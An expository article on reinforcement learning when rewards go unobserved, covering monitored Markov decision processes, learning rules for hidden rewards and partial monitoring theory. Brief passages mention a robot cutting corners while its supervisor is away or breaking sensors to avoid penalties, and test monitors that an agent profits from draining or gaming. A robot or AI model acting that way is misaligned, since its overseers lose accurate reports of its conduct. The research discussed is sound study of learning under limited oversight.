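# Reinforcement learning when the outcomes of some actions are never observed

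## What a learning agent sees and what can stay hidden

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and getting a numerical score for each. Researchers call the program the agent, whatever it acts on the environment, and the score the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to work that out from the rewards. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees the reward after every action, but in practice it often doesn't. A robot may act while nobody is there to score it, or in a place where no sensor reaches. The agent may never see the reward for some actions, however often it tries them.

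### The standard model

The usual mathematical model of the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes a state (for example, where the robot is and which dishes are dirty) and picks an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives the reward, or a distribution over rewards if rewards are random. Both functions depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The agent knows neither function at the start.

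A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of taking each action. Comparing two policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the standard choice is the discounted return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, works an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 it would care about the next reward and nothing else. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. A reward of r at every step forever adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is 100r when γ = 0.99.

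An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. At least one exists if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the two functions don't change over time. The agent has to find one without being given the functions.

A bandit is an MDP with a single state. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a gambling machine. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, describe an agent in a room with k such machines and a fixed number of pulls. No pull changes the agent's situation, so the agent only has to learn which machine pays best.

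Even here, an agent can settle on the worse machine. Suppose machine A pays 0.4 every time, while machine B pays 1 half of the time and nothing otherwise, for a better average of 0.5. If the agent tries each machine once and then always plays the one that paid more, there is a 50% chance that B pays nothing on its one trial, and the agent then stays with A and never discovers its mistake. To avoid this, it must sometimes explore by playing a machine with a worse record so far, rather than exploit the one with the best record. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that collecting information competes with earning reward because the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes.

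That story depends on the agent seeing the payoff each time it pulls B. With enough pulls, the average settles down and the agent learns what B is worth, though it may earn less while exploring. Now suppose that B pays its winnings into an account whose balance the agent cannot check. The money is just as real, but the agent learns nothing about how much B pays, even after a thousand pulls.

### Rewards that count without showing

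*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that does chores and learns from the homeowner's reactions and from smart sensors. It earns a positive reward for washing the dishes and a negative one for spilling water on the floor. But when the owner is out and the sensors are broken or don't cover the room, the robot doesn't see the reward. Papers on this problem write ⊥ in place of the missing number, meaning "unobserved reward".

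By convention, the environment generates a reward whether or not the robot sees it. A spill lowers the robot's true return by the same amount whether the owner is out or watching. A separate process, which Parisi and colleagues call the monitor, determines whether the robot sees the reward, but it has no influence on the environment's reward.

A reward can exist even when nobody gives it to the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task stays the same because the supervisor, if present, would still give the same rewards. The reward here therefore represents what the people who set the task want done, and the number the agent sees is a report of it. This is a sensible modelling decision. Without it, a robot that waits for its owner to leave before cutting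 corners would be doing nothing wrong by its own objective, and a robot could avoid all penalties by breaking the sensors.

Parisi and colleagues find it awkward to treat the reward as merely delayed until the owner finds the puddle in the evening. A reward that arrives hours later depends on what the robot did earlier in the day, which breaks the Markov assumption unless the state includes a long record of past actions. The water may also dry before the owner gets home, or the robot may spill only where the owner never looks. In those cases no reward arrives later either, even though spilling the water was still a bad thing to do.

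These papers cite ordinary reasons why rewards may go unobserved. People have limited time, and a human supervisor may never be available in the evening. Hardware fails; Kazemipour and colleagues point to work on radiation faults in microprocessors and on silent data corruption in large computer systems. Some rewards are available in training but not in deployment, since the instruments that score a robot in the laboratory may not be present where it works. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, note that supplying rewards may take cameras, sensors or a human expert, which makes long exploration expensive. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use the example of a plant-watering robot whose owners want all their plants watered while they are away but may not want to pay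 for a moisture sensor in every pot.

These cases motivate the research, but the experiments in all four papers run in small simulated worlds, mostly grids of cells. The researchers decide which rewards to hide, so they can check the agent's behaviour against the true rewards.

### Four things that "no reward" can mean

In ordinary speech, "the robot got no reward for that" could describe any of four situations. They call for different behaviour, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing them.

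| Situation | What the agent has on record | What another attempt can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The action is untried | Nothing | Possibly its reward |
| The agent tried it and saw a zero | The number 0 | A further sample of a reward it can see |
| The reward is sometimes hidden | ⊥ on some attempts, a number on others | The reward, if conditions or luck allow |
| The reward is never shown | ⊥ on every attempt | Nothing about the reward |

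An agent learns something from a zero it can see. If the robot moves a clean plate from one shelf to another and the owner scores that at 0, the robot learns that the action is worth little either way. Researchers call rewards sparse when an agent sees zeros nearly all the time and an informative reward only occasionally, for instance on finishing a long task. Such problems are hard because the agent may explore for a long time before it sees anything but zeros, though each zero is accurate. Hiding rewards creates a different difficulty. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling observe that it can arise even where informative rewards are plentiful, if the few that matter most are hidden.

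Recording ⊥ as 0 can make an agent's recorded reward much higher than its true reward. Parisi and colleagues show this with an agent that moves between three states, A, B and C. A round trip between B and C gives a reward of +1 one way and −1 the other, for a total of 0. A round trip between A and B gives +2 one way and −10 the other, for a total of −8. Before each move the agent can ask to see the reward, without penalty, and if it doesn't ask it gets ⊥. An agent that records ⊥ as 0 will ask on the +2 move but not on the −10 move. Its recorded total then rises by 2 on every round trip between A and B, while its true total falls by 8.

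An agent can treat unobserved rewards as zero, or it can discard those attempts and learn only from the rewards it observes. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report that both shortcuts can lead to worse policies than the agent could have had.

An action whose reward came back as ⊥ also differs from one the agent has never tried, because the agent can still learn where the action leads. The papers assume that the agent always sees the state, so a robot that carries a vase to an unmonitored room learns that the action takes it to that room, but not what reward it earned. In the better-known partially observable MDP, the agent instead sees its rewards but has to guess at the state.

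The hardest cases to tell apart are a reward that is sometimes observed and one that never will be. In the first case, observation can depend on conditions, such as the owner being at home, or on chance. In one experiment by Kazemipour and colleagues, the agent sees its reward on only 5 per cent of attempts even with monitoring switched on. Such an agent will often record a run of ⊥s before the first number, and until then its record looks just like that of an action whose reward is never observed. Persisting is worthwhile if the reward is sometimes observed, but if it never is, more attempts teach the agent nothing about the reward, and each still brings a gain or loss that the agent doesn't see.

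### LEFT, UP and RIGHT

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this last case with a drawing of an agent that has three actions. RIGHT leads to a snake, and UP leads to some gold bars. LEFT leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, and the agent can never observe which.

The drawing has no numbers in it. The same paper does attach numbers to these objects in Bottleneck, a grid task from its experiments: −10 for reaching the snake, 0.1 for the gold and 1 for the chest. Borrowing them gives a small bandit with one state and three arms:

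| Action | What the agent sees | True reward if LEFT holds the chest | True reward if LEFT holds a snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHT | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| UP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LEFT | ⊥ | 1 | −10 |

The borrowing changes whether we know that caution is correct. In Bottleneck, the agent never sees the rewards of some cells, and the experimenters set those rewards to −10, as bad as the snake, so that the agent is right to be cautious about them. The drawing doesn't specify the reward for LEFT, so an agent that avoids LEFT may be avoiding a snake or missing the best reward available.

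Going LEFT once instead of UP gains the agent 0.9 if the chest is there and loses it 10.1 if the snake is. If the agent faces the same choice forever with γ = 0.99, always going UP has a discounted return of 10, while always going LEFT has a return of 100 with the chest and −1,000 with the snake. The agent is supposed to maximize this return, but its record for LEFT is ⊥, ⊥, ⊥ in both cases.

The agent also doesn't know at the outset that LEFT belongs in the "never shown" row. After one attempt that returns ⊥, the reward might still be one that appears one time in twenty. The agent therefore knows neither the reward for LEFT nor whether it will ever observe that reward, and repeated attempts give it evidence only about the second. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent keeps trying LEFT for a while, then avoids it as if the snake were there.

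## A model in which a separate process decides which rewards are shown

Whether the agent should try LEFT again depends on what controls whether rewards are shown. If a sensor needs switching on, the agent should switch it on first, and if rewards appear only when the owner is home, it should wait for the owner. An agent can learn such rules if they are regular. In February 2024, Parisi and colleagues proposed modeling whatever controls this as a Markov decision process, like the environment, with its own states, actions and rewards. This second process is called the monitor, and the two together form a monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP.

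### The two processes

| | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| State | sᵉ, such as where the robot is | sᵐ, such as whether a camera is on |
| Action | aᵉ, such as washing a plate | aᵐ, such as asking for a score |
| The next state depends on | sᵉ and aᵉ | sᵐ, aᵐ, sᵉ and aᵉ |
| The reward depends on | sᵉ and aᵉ | sᵐ and aᵐ |
| Does the agent see the reward? | Only if the monitor shows it | Always |

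At every step, the agent sees the states of the environment and the monitor, together called the joint state, and chooses an action for each, together called the joint action. The robot can affect the monitor by moving, for example by walking up to a switch, but the monitor does not affect the environment.

The monitor function links the two halves by taking the true environment reward, the monitor's state and the monitor action, and returning either a number or ⊥. The general definition allows any number. Parisi and colleagues give the example of clipping, a common practice in which a program limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In the three-state example above, clipping would turn the +2 and −10 of the trip between A and B into +1 and −1. The agent would then value this trip and the one between B and C equally, although the first is worse by 8. To rule such cases out, most of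 the theory assumes a truthful monitor, which returns either the true reward or ⊥. That is a strong assumption if the monitor is a person, since people make scoring mistakes.

The agent's objective is to maximize the expected value of

(r₁ᵉ + r₁ᵐ) + γ(r₂ᵉ + r₂ᵐ) + γ²(r₃ᵉ + r₃ᵐ) + …

where rᵉ is the true environment reward, shown or not, and rᵐ is the monitor reward. The monitor reward is usually a cost, such as the price of a supervisor's time, though the definition also allows positive ones. The monitor function doesn't appear in the sum. An optimal policy therefore exists in every Mon-MDP, even one that hides every reward, and the open question is whether the agent can find it.

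Suppose that in one step of interaction, the robot is carrying a bucket across the living room and can request a score for a penalty of 0.2.

1. The agent sees the joint state: it is in the living room with a full bucket, and somebody is available to score it.
2. It picks a joint action, which is to hurry and to ask.
3. The environment moves on. Water spills, and the environment generates a reward of −10.
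4. The monitor moves on too, and generates a reward of −0.2 because the agent asked.
5. The monitor function returns −10, and the agent records −10 and −0.2 along with the new joint state.

This step adds −10.2 to the robot's true total. If the robot hadn't asked, it would have recorded ⊥ and 0, but the step would still have added −10. Asking therefore lowers the total by 0.2. With a monitor like this one, an agent should ask only while it is still learning the rewards.

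### What a monitor can be

Kazemipour and colleagues give formulas for the monitors in their experiments. Each has a parameter ρ, the probability that the reward appears when the conditions for seeing it are met.

| Monitor | When the reward appears, with probability ρ | Monitor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | When the agent asks | −0.2 for each request |
| Button | While the monitor is on; bumping into a button flips it | −0.2 for each step that it is on |
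| Full-Random | At any step, whatever the agent does | 0 |
| N-Supporters | When the agent picks the one supporter, out of N, who is present | −0.2 for the right one, +0.001 for a wrong one |
| Level-Up | While the monitor is at its top level | −0.2 for each attempt to climb, 0 for staying put |

With the Button monitor, the agent has to walk to a button to switch the monitor on or off, because it has no separate monitor action. Seeing a reward in one corner of the grid may therefore require a detour to another. The monitor starts each episode on or off at random. If it starts on, the best policy is to make a detour to switch it off before heading for the goal.

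Full-Random gives the agent no control over whether a reward is shown, so it can only repeat the action in case the reward appears next time. A variant, Semi-Random, always shows rewards of zero and shows other rewards half of the time. An agent given this rule could infer from a ⊥ that the hidden reward was not zero, except where rewards are never shown.

N-Supporters gives the agent a small reward for requesting a supporter that is absent. Parisi and colleagues tested a version with five supporters and pointed out why it is awkward. Until the agent has seen the goal's reward of 1, a correct request usually gets it a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.2, while a wrong request gets it ⊥ and a reward of 0.001. An agent that relies on its experience so far will therefore prefer the wrong request. Once the agent knows the way to the goal, the best policy is also to keep requesting absent supporters,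 because it receives the extra 0.001 each time.

In Level-Up, the monitor starts at the bottom level. Each level has one correct action that raises the monitor by one level, and a wrong action sends it back to the bottom. With three levels, the agent needs two correct actions in a row to reach the top. If it guesses among the three actions that can raise the level, it succeeds one time in nine. Even without a mistake, reaching the top reduces the agent's total reward by 0.4, but it can then stay there without penalty.

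The 2024 experiments also included monitors that can stop working during an episode. One is on at the start of each episode and has a 20 per cent chance of failing at every step, so it lasts five steps on average and then stays off until the next episode. Another runs on a battery with seven units of charge, and the agent earns an extra reward of 1 if it reaches the goal with the battery flat. The agent's best policy is to turn the monitor on and waste time, for instance by bumping into walls, until the charge is gone. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the paper on exploration by Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, suggests that a monitor's state could also include the location of a human expert.

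### Two older models

The closest earlier work is on active reinforcement learning, which Schulze and Evans studied in 2018 and Krueger and colleagues in 2020. As Kazemipour and colleagues describe it, the agent can always observe a reward by accepting a penalty. In the terms above, this is an Ask monitor with ρ = 1. The agent has to decide how often to ask and when it knows enough to stop. Because asking always works, the problem with LEFT can't arise, and the agent never has to find a button before it can observe rewards.

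Mohammedalamen and Bowling note that a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) hides the state instead of the reward. In a POMDP, two states can look the same but call for different actions, so the agent has to use its past observations to guess which one it is in. In a Mon-MDP, the agent always knows the joint state, so an optimal policy needs no memory, and an agent that has learned the reward function can plan as in an ordinary MDP.

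### Which problems the agent can solve

Parisi and colleagues determine when hidden rewards make a problem impossible by considering what the agent could ever find out. Two Mon-MDPs with the same joint states, actions and transitions and the same monitor rewards are indistinguishable if every possible record has the same probability in both, whatever policy the agent follows and for however long. A record consists of the states, the actions, the monitor rewards and whatever the monitor showed in place of the environment rewards. The two versions of the three-armed bandit, with a chest or a snake behind LEFT, are indistinguishable because LEFT returns ⊥ in both.

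The 2024 definition also lets the monitor function differ between the two. Read literally, this definition would leave almost nothing certain, because a monitor that reported a −10 as a 1 could make a terrible action fit the record of a good one. Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this by keeping one truthful monitor function fixed and varying only the environment's mean rewards. The candidates are then all the reward functions that fit everything the agent could observe.

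A Mon-MDP is solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every candidate, and unsolvable if no policy is. The bandit gives an example of each:

- If the agent can ask to see the reward for LEFT and the monitor answers, the problem is solvable. After enough requests, the agent knows whether LEFT pays 1 or −10.
- If the monitor never shows the reward for LEFT, the problem is unsolvable. Going LEFT is optimal with the chest and going UP is optimal with the snake, and no policy is optimal in both cases.

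An algorithm can still be optimal by luck in an unsolvable problem. For example, one that always goes LEFT, whatever it observes, is optimal whenever the chest is there. But an algorithm that chooses a policy from its record gets the same record in both cases, so it chooses the same policy in both and is wrong in one of them.

Parisi and colleagues call an unsolvable problem hopeless if every reward function is a candidate. This happens when the monitor never shows any reward for LEFT, UP or RIGHT, so the agent can't even tell the gold from the snake. (The monitor function has to stay fixed here too. Otherwise a Mon-MDP with a working monitor would always be distinguishable from the one in question, and no problem would count as hopeless.) The agent can still learn where its actions lead and maximize the monitor's own rewards, but it learns nothing about the task's rewards. When only LEFT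 is hidden, it can learn that UP beats RIGHT under every candidate. For problems like this, which are unsolvable but not hopeless, Parisi and colleagues suggest the minimax-optimal policy, the one that does best under the worst candidate.

Kazemipour and colleagues use "solvable" more strictly, only for Mon-MDPs in which the agent can observe each reward under some circumstances, so that only one candidate is left. If the agent can never observe even one of the rewards, the problem is unsolvable in their sense.

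The two usages differ when the hidden reward couldn't change the decision. Suppose the agent knows from the start that the reward for LEFT is never more than 0.05, perhaps because the designers fixed the scale, and it has seen that the reward for UP is 0.1. It will never observe the reward for LEFT, so the problem is unsolvable by the stricter usage. But going UP is optimal under every candidate, which makes the problem solvable by the 2024 definition.

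The agent has to know about the limit, though, and the 2024 definition puts no such limit on hidden rewards. Without that knowledge, the agent cannot rule out a candidate in which LEFT has a reward of 1, and the problem is unsolvable in both senses. A hidden reward can also be harmless without any limit. If every episode begins with the same forced move and the monitor never shows its reward, that reward adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not affect which policy is best.

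The stricter usage is easier to check because it only requires going through the rewards one by one. The 2024 definition is a better test of whether the agent is worse off for not knowing some rewards, because it depends on whether those rewards could change what the agent should do.

### What to do with a ⊥

Parisi and colleagues also ran experiments in 2024 to see what happens when an ordinary learning algorithm meets a ⊥. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm updates it:

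Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The formula can't be used when r is ⊥, because r must be a number.

The tests used a 3×3 grid, where the agent started in the top-left corner and earned 1 for reaching a goal. In the Simple task, it could ask to see its reward, but received a reward of −0.2 each time it asked. The Penalty task added cells with a reward of −10, and the Button task replaced asking with a button in the bottom-right corner. Each method had 100 runs of 10,000 steps.

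Counting ⊥ as zero failed in all three tasks. In Simple, the agent gave up some reward to see the goal's reward, because it would otherwise have counted that reward as zero. In Penalty, it walked over the −10 cells without asking to see their rewards, because it recorded an unseen −10 as 0. In the task with the button, it again ignored the penalties, switched the monitor on and went to the goal.

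Other constants did no better. When ⊥ counted as −10, the agent always sought monitoring, because every unseen step appeared to give a reward of −10 and asking reduced the reward by only 0.2. When ⊥ counted as 1, the agent never asked and never went to the goal. It wandered about instead, because each unseen step counted as a reward of 1. The failure at −10 matters for any cautious agent, because assuming the worst about every ⊥ is a mistake when the agent has already seen the same reward at another time and could use that value.

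Skipping the update whenever the monitor returned ⊥ also failed. In Simple and Penalty, the agent ended up asking in every cell because it had learned only about actions that included asking. In Button, it walked to the goal when the monitor was on and moved at random when the monitor was off. The result also depended on the table's initial values. If these were high, the entries for not asking never came down, so in Simple and Penalty the agent never asked and acted at random.

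The next method kept two tables, one for environment rewards and one for monitor rewards, so that a ⊥ would interrupt learning only in the first. This worked in Simple and Penalty, but it failed in Button when the agent chose the action with the highest sum of the two values. With the monitor on, the environment table gave the highest value to going down along the safe path. The monitor table gave the highest value to going right, across the penalty cells, because that was the quickest way to end the episode and the negative monitor rewards. Neither action had the highest sum, so the agent stayed in the top-left corner, walking into the wall. Letting the environment table choose first fixed this, but the agent then never switched the monitor off.

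Only the reward model solved all three tasks. For each environment state and action, the agent keeps the average R̂ of the rewards it has actually seen and uses it as the environment reward in every update, whether or not the monitor shows anything at that step. When it sees a new reward x, it updates the average by

R̂ ← [(N − 1) R̂ + x] / N

where N counts the times it has seen that reward, including this one. When it gets ⊥, it leaves the average alone but still updates the Q-table, using R̂ plus the monitor reward for r. This works because the environment's reward doesn't depend on the monitor. A robot that has once seen −10 for spilling water can charge itself −10 for every later spill, with or without an audience.

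Parisi and colleagues proved that the method converges to an optimal policy in any finite Mon-MDP where the agent can get from every joint state to every other, the monitor is truthful, and the agent can get the monitor to show the reward for every environment state and action. The agent must also keep exploring forever while increasingly following its table, and reduce its learning rate suitably. Under these conditions, the agent sees every reward infinitely often, so its average for each reward approaches the true mean, and the method then behaves like ordinary Q-learning with the right rewards. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the bandit in which LEFT gives a reward of at most 0.05 violates the condition that every reward can be shown, but an agent that knows this limit can still learn to go UP.

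Learning with the reward model still takes longer. The paper compared it with an "oracle", a learner that has the same monitor costs but always sees the environment reward. The table gives the average number of steps before the policy became and stayed optimal, counting only the runs that succeeded. The noisy version added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each reward, and the researchers allowed 100,000 steps for it.

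| Task | Oracle | Reward model | Oracle, noisy | Reward model, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 6,703 | 10,790 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 5,686 | 9,793 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | 5,640 | 11,312 |
| Five supporters | 1,568 | 2,146 | 23,087 | 56,346 |
| Monitor that fails at random | 1,911 | 2,109 | 26,977 | 58,790 |
| Monitor on a battery | 2,157 | 2,252 | 20,197 | 47,342 |

When rewards are fixed, the agent needs to see each one only once, and in most of the tasks the reward model is not much slower than the oracle. When rewards are noisy, the agent has to average over many observations, and it needs between 1.6 and 2.4 times as many steps as the oracle. It also failed in up to 3% of runs on the harder tasks. The researchers attribute much of the delay to exploration, because their agent tried actions at random when it would have done better to use its monitored time on rewards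 it hadn't yet seen.

In all six tasks, the agent could eventually see every reward. It never sees the reward for LEFT, so the reward model has no observations to average. A model that generalizes from one state to another might estimate the reward from similar actions, as Mohammedalamen and Bowling later tried, but a plain table can't. Its entry for LEFT stays at the initial value the programmer chose, and the agent uses that value as the reward when it updates the Q-table. If the value is 1, the agent eventually always goes LEFT, and if it is −10, the agent goes UP.

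## When hidden outcomes can be inferred from other actions

If an agent estimates each action's reward separately in a table of averages, it has nothing to enter for LEFT. But suppose it passes a gap in the wall whenever it goes UP, and can see through the gap what lies to the left. It could then work out the reward for LEFT without ever observing that reward. The theory of partial monitoring covers such cases, in which a learner makes repeated decisions and sees a signal that may differ from its loss. The theory includes an exact test of whether the signals are enough to learn from.

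### Losses and signals

A finite partial monitoring game runs for n rounds. In each round, the environment picks one of finitely many outcomes, and the learner picks one of finitely many actions without knowing the outcome. Two matrices define the game. For each action and outcome, the loss matrix L gives the loss (a reward with its sign reversed), and the feedback matrix Φ gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices from the start, but during the game it sees only the signals.

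One standard example is apple tasting, as Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) describe it in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*. A seller gets one apple per round and decides whether to taste it. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten, but the seller can't sell a tasted apple and so bears a fixed cost. An untasted apple goes to a customer. If it is rotten, the seller bears a cost for that too, but never finds out. With a cost of 1 for tasting and 5 for selling a rotten apple, the two matrices are:

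| Action | Loss if good | Loss if rotten | Signal if good | Signal if rotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0 | 5 | none | none |
| Taste | 1 | 1 | "good" | "rotten" |

Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, find the same game in a service that answers questions with two language models, one cheap and one expensive. If the service sends out the cheap model's answer, it never learns whether the answer was right. They assume the expensive model is correct, so the service can pay 1 to query it and check the cheap model's answer against it.

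The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If the seller sells 100 apples untasted and 30 are rotten, the loss is 150. Tasting all of them would have cost 100, so the regret is 50. The minimax regret of a game is the expected regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible sequence of outcomes. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds n, the learner's worst-case average regret per round stays about the same. If it grows more slowly, that average shrinks towards zero.

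These games are simpler than Mon-MDPs in two ways. First, they have no states, so an action never changes the learner's situation. Parisi and colleagues believe Mon-MDPs were the first extension of partial monitoring to sequential decisions. Second, the learner knows Φ, so it knows before the first round that it will never observe the reward for LEFT. An agent in a Mon-MDP has to infer this from a run of ⊥s, and the theory of partial monitoring doesn't cover how long that run should be.

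### Why differences in loss are enough

To find the best action, a learner only needs to know how much better or worse each action is than the others. In one version of the "dueling bandit", the learner picks two items, earns the sum of their rewards and sees only a noisy measurement of the difference between those rewards. It can find the best item from these differences, but it can't tell whether all the items are good or all are bad, because raising every reward by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged.

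Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, state the condition for learning a difference from signals. It uses a function v that assigns a number to each action and signal. Two actions a and b are globally observable if some v satisfies

Σ_c v(c, Φ(c, i)) = L(a, i) − L(b, i) for every outcome i,

where the sum runs over all the actions c. The left side depends only on signals and the right side only on losses.

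Such a function lets the learner estimate the difference without seeing either loss. The learner picks an action c at random with probability P(c), which is above zero for every action, and uses v(c, signal)/P(c) as its estimate. On average, each action contributes P(c) × v(c, signal)/P(c) = v(c, signal). These contributions add up to the left side of the equation, so the average estimate equals the true difference in loss.

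For the apples, the cost of selling minus the cost of tasting is 0 − 1 = −1 if the apple is good and 5 − 1 = 4 if it is rotten. The seller can set v to −1 for tasting a good apple, 4 for tasting a rotten one, and 0 for selling. A seller who tastes one apple in ten records −10 for each good apple tasted, 40 for each rotten one tasted, and 0 for each apple sold. If a tenth of the apples are rotten, these records average −0.5. This matches the actual difference, since selling costs 0.5 per apple on average and tasting costs 1.

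The gap in the wall works in the same way. The loss for LEFT minus the loss for UP is −0.9 when the chest is there and 10.1 when the snake is. The agent sees which one is there whenever it goes UP, so it can learn what LEFT is worth from UP alone, with v taking these two values for UP and 0 for the other actions.

For some games no such v exists, because two mixes of outcomes produce each signal with the same frequency, whatever the learner does, but give different values for the difference in loss. The learner then cannot tell the two mixes apart, however long it plays, so it cannot learn the difference. A suitable v can still exist when such mixes give different losses, as they do in the dueling bandit, as long as they give the same difference in loss.

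### What the signals cost

A signal is more useful if the learner can get it without giving up much reward. That depends on which actions supply the signal and when those actions are worth taking anyway.

Each action is best for some mixes of outcomes, or for none. Selling is best when fewer than one apple in five is rotten, and tasting is best when more are. Two actions are neighbours if the regions in which they are best share a border, where a small change in the mix can change which action is better. Selling and tasting are neighbours because their regions meet at one rotten apple in five, where the two actions are equally good. With more than two outcomes, the regions must share a full side, not just a corner.

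A pair of neighbours is locally observable if some v satisfies the equation using only signals from the two neighbours and from any other actions that are also best along the whole border between the two. A game is globally or locally observable if every pair of neighbours is. Local observability implies global observability, but not the other way round.

Local observability matters most when two actions are nearly equally good, because the learner then needs many signals to tell them apart. In a locally observable game, the actions that provide those signals are also nearly the best, so the learner loses little by playing them. In other games, the learner may have to get its signals from a clearly worse action.

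These conditions sort every finite game into one of four classes. The last column shows the regret after a million rounds, ignoring constants that depend on the game.

| Class | Condition | Growth of minimax regret | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No two actions are neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, with neighbours | √n | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
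| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n | 1,000,000 |

In a trivial game, one action is best for every mix, so the learner can take it from the start and ignore the signals. Kirschner and colleagues give an example in which the first action always has a reward of 1, the second always has a reward of 0, and the learner observes nothing after either. If the assumptions are loosened so that the first reward might be negative, any learner has regret proportional to n either when that reward is positive or when it is negative. The limit of 0.05 on the reward for LEFT mattered for the same reason.

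### Who proved the classification

Rustichini began the study of partial monitoring in 1999, using a somewhat different definition of regret. Two years later, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved that regret grows in proportion to n in every game that isn't globally observable, and no faster than n^(3/4) in the rest, as Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012) recount in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the n^(3/4) bound to n^(2/3), gave a game in which no learner can do better, and asked which games allow slower growth.

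Bartók and his coauthors answered this question in 2010 for almost all games with two outcomes, and in 2011 for any finite number, assuming that the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The 2011 work introduced local observability, the condition that separates easy games from hard ones. Dean Foster and Alexander Rakhlin then found an algorithm that achieves √n regret in easy games even when an adversary picks the outcomes. In 2014, they worked with Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári on a paper that classified nearly all adversarial games. The paper also gave the lower bound for hard games. The lower bound for easy games comes from a 2013 paper by Antos and others.

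The 2014 classification left out games with degenerate actions, which are best only on a border and never the single best choice. Lattimore and Szepesvári filled this gap in 2018 and also corrected errors in the earlier proofs. A learner may need a degenerate action for its signals, but trying it at a small fixed rate brings in signals too slowly for √n regret. The loss of such an action is a weighted average of the losses of the two neighbours whose border it lies on, so the 2018 algorithm can move some probability from the neighbours to the degenerate action, in proportion to those weights, without raising the expected loss.

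The 2018 bound for easy games still contained a game-dependent constant that can be arbitrarily large, even when the numbers of actions and outcomes are fixed. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) removes this constant for easy games without degenerate actions, but it proves that a suitable algorithm exists without constructing one.

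### Apple tasting is easy

The only two actions, selling and tasting, are neighbours, and the function v above uses signals from tasting alone. The game is therefore locally observable, and its minimax regret grows like √n. Although the result of every sale is hidden, this is the same rate as in an ordinary bandit, where the learner sees the loss of every action it takes.

A rough calculation shows where √n comes from. Suppose that selling is better than tasting by δ per apple. The seller needs on the order of 1/δ² tastings to be confident of this, and each costs δ more than a sale, so finding out costs about 1/δ in total. Even tasting all n apples would cost only δn more than selling them. The smaller of 1/δ and δn is never more than √n, which it reaches when δ = 1/√n. Bartók and colleagues use the same calculation to explain an algorithm that drops an action once there is strong evidence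 that a neighbour is better.

### A hard game: paying to ask

Lattimore and Szepesvári's main example is a spam filter with three actions. It can label an email "spam" or "not spam", with a loss of 1 for a mistake, or answer "don't know", with a loss of c. Only "don't know" reveals the true label. The loss from guessing "spam" minus the loss from guessing "not spam" is −1 for a spam email and 1 for a normal one. The game is globally observable because v can take these values for "don't know" and 0 for both guesses.

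The game's class depends on c. Always making the better of the two guesses has an average loss of at most 0.5 per email, since at least half of the emails are of one kind. If c is 0.8, "don't know" is at least 0.3 worse than the better guess, so it is never the best action. The two guesses are then neighbours, and neither gives any signal, so the game is hard and regret grows like n^(2/3).

Suppose the filter asks m times and then sticks with the guess that looks better. Asking adds regret proportional to m. The filter's estimate of the difference between the guesses has an error on the order of 1/√m, so choosing the wrong one can add regret of about n/√m over the remaining emails. Asking more often increases the first amount and reduces the second, and the two balance when m is about n^(2/3). For a million emails, that means about 10,000 questions and regret on the order of 10,000.

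If c is 0.3, "don't know" is the best answer whenever between 30 and 70 per cent of the mail is spam. The filter can then compare each guess with "don't know", as the apple seller compares selling with tasting, instead of comparing the two guesses directly, so the game is easy. If c is exactly 0.5, "don't know" is a degenerate action, best only when half the mail is spam, and the game is still easy. If c is 0, the game is trivial, since the filter can ask about every email without penalty.

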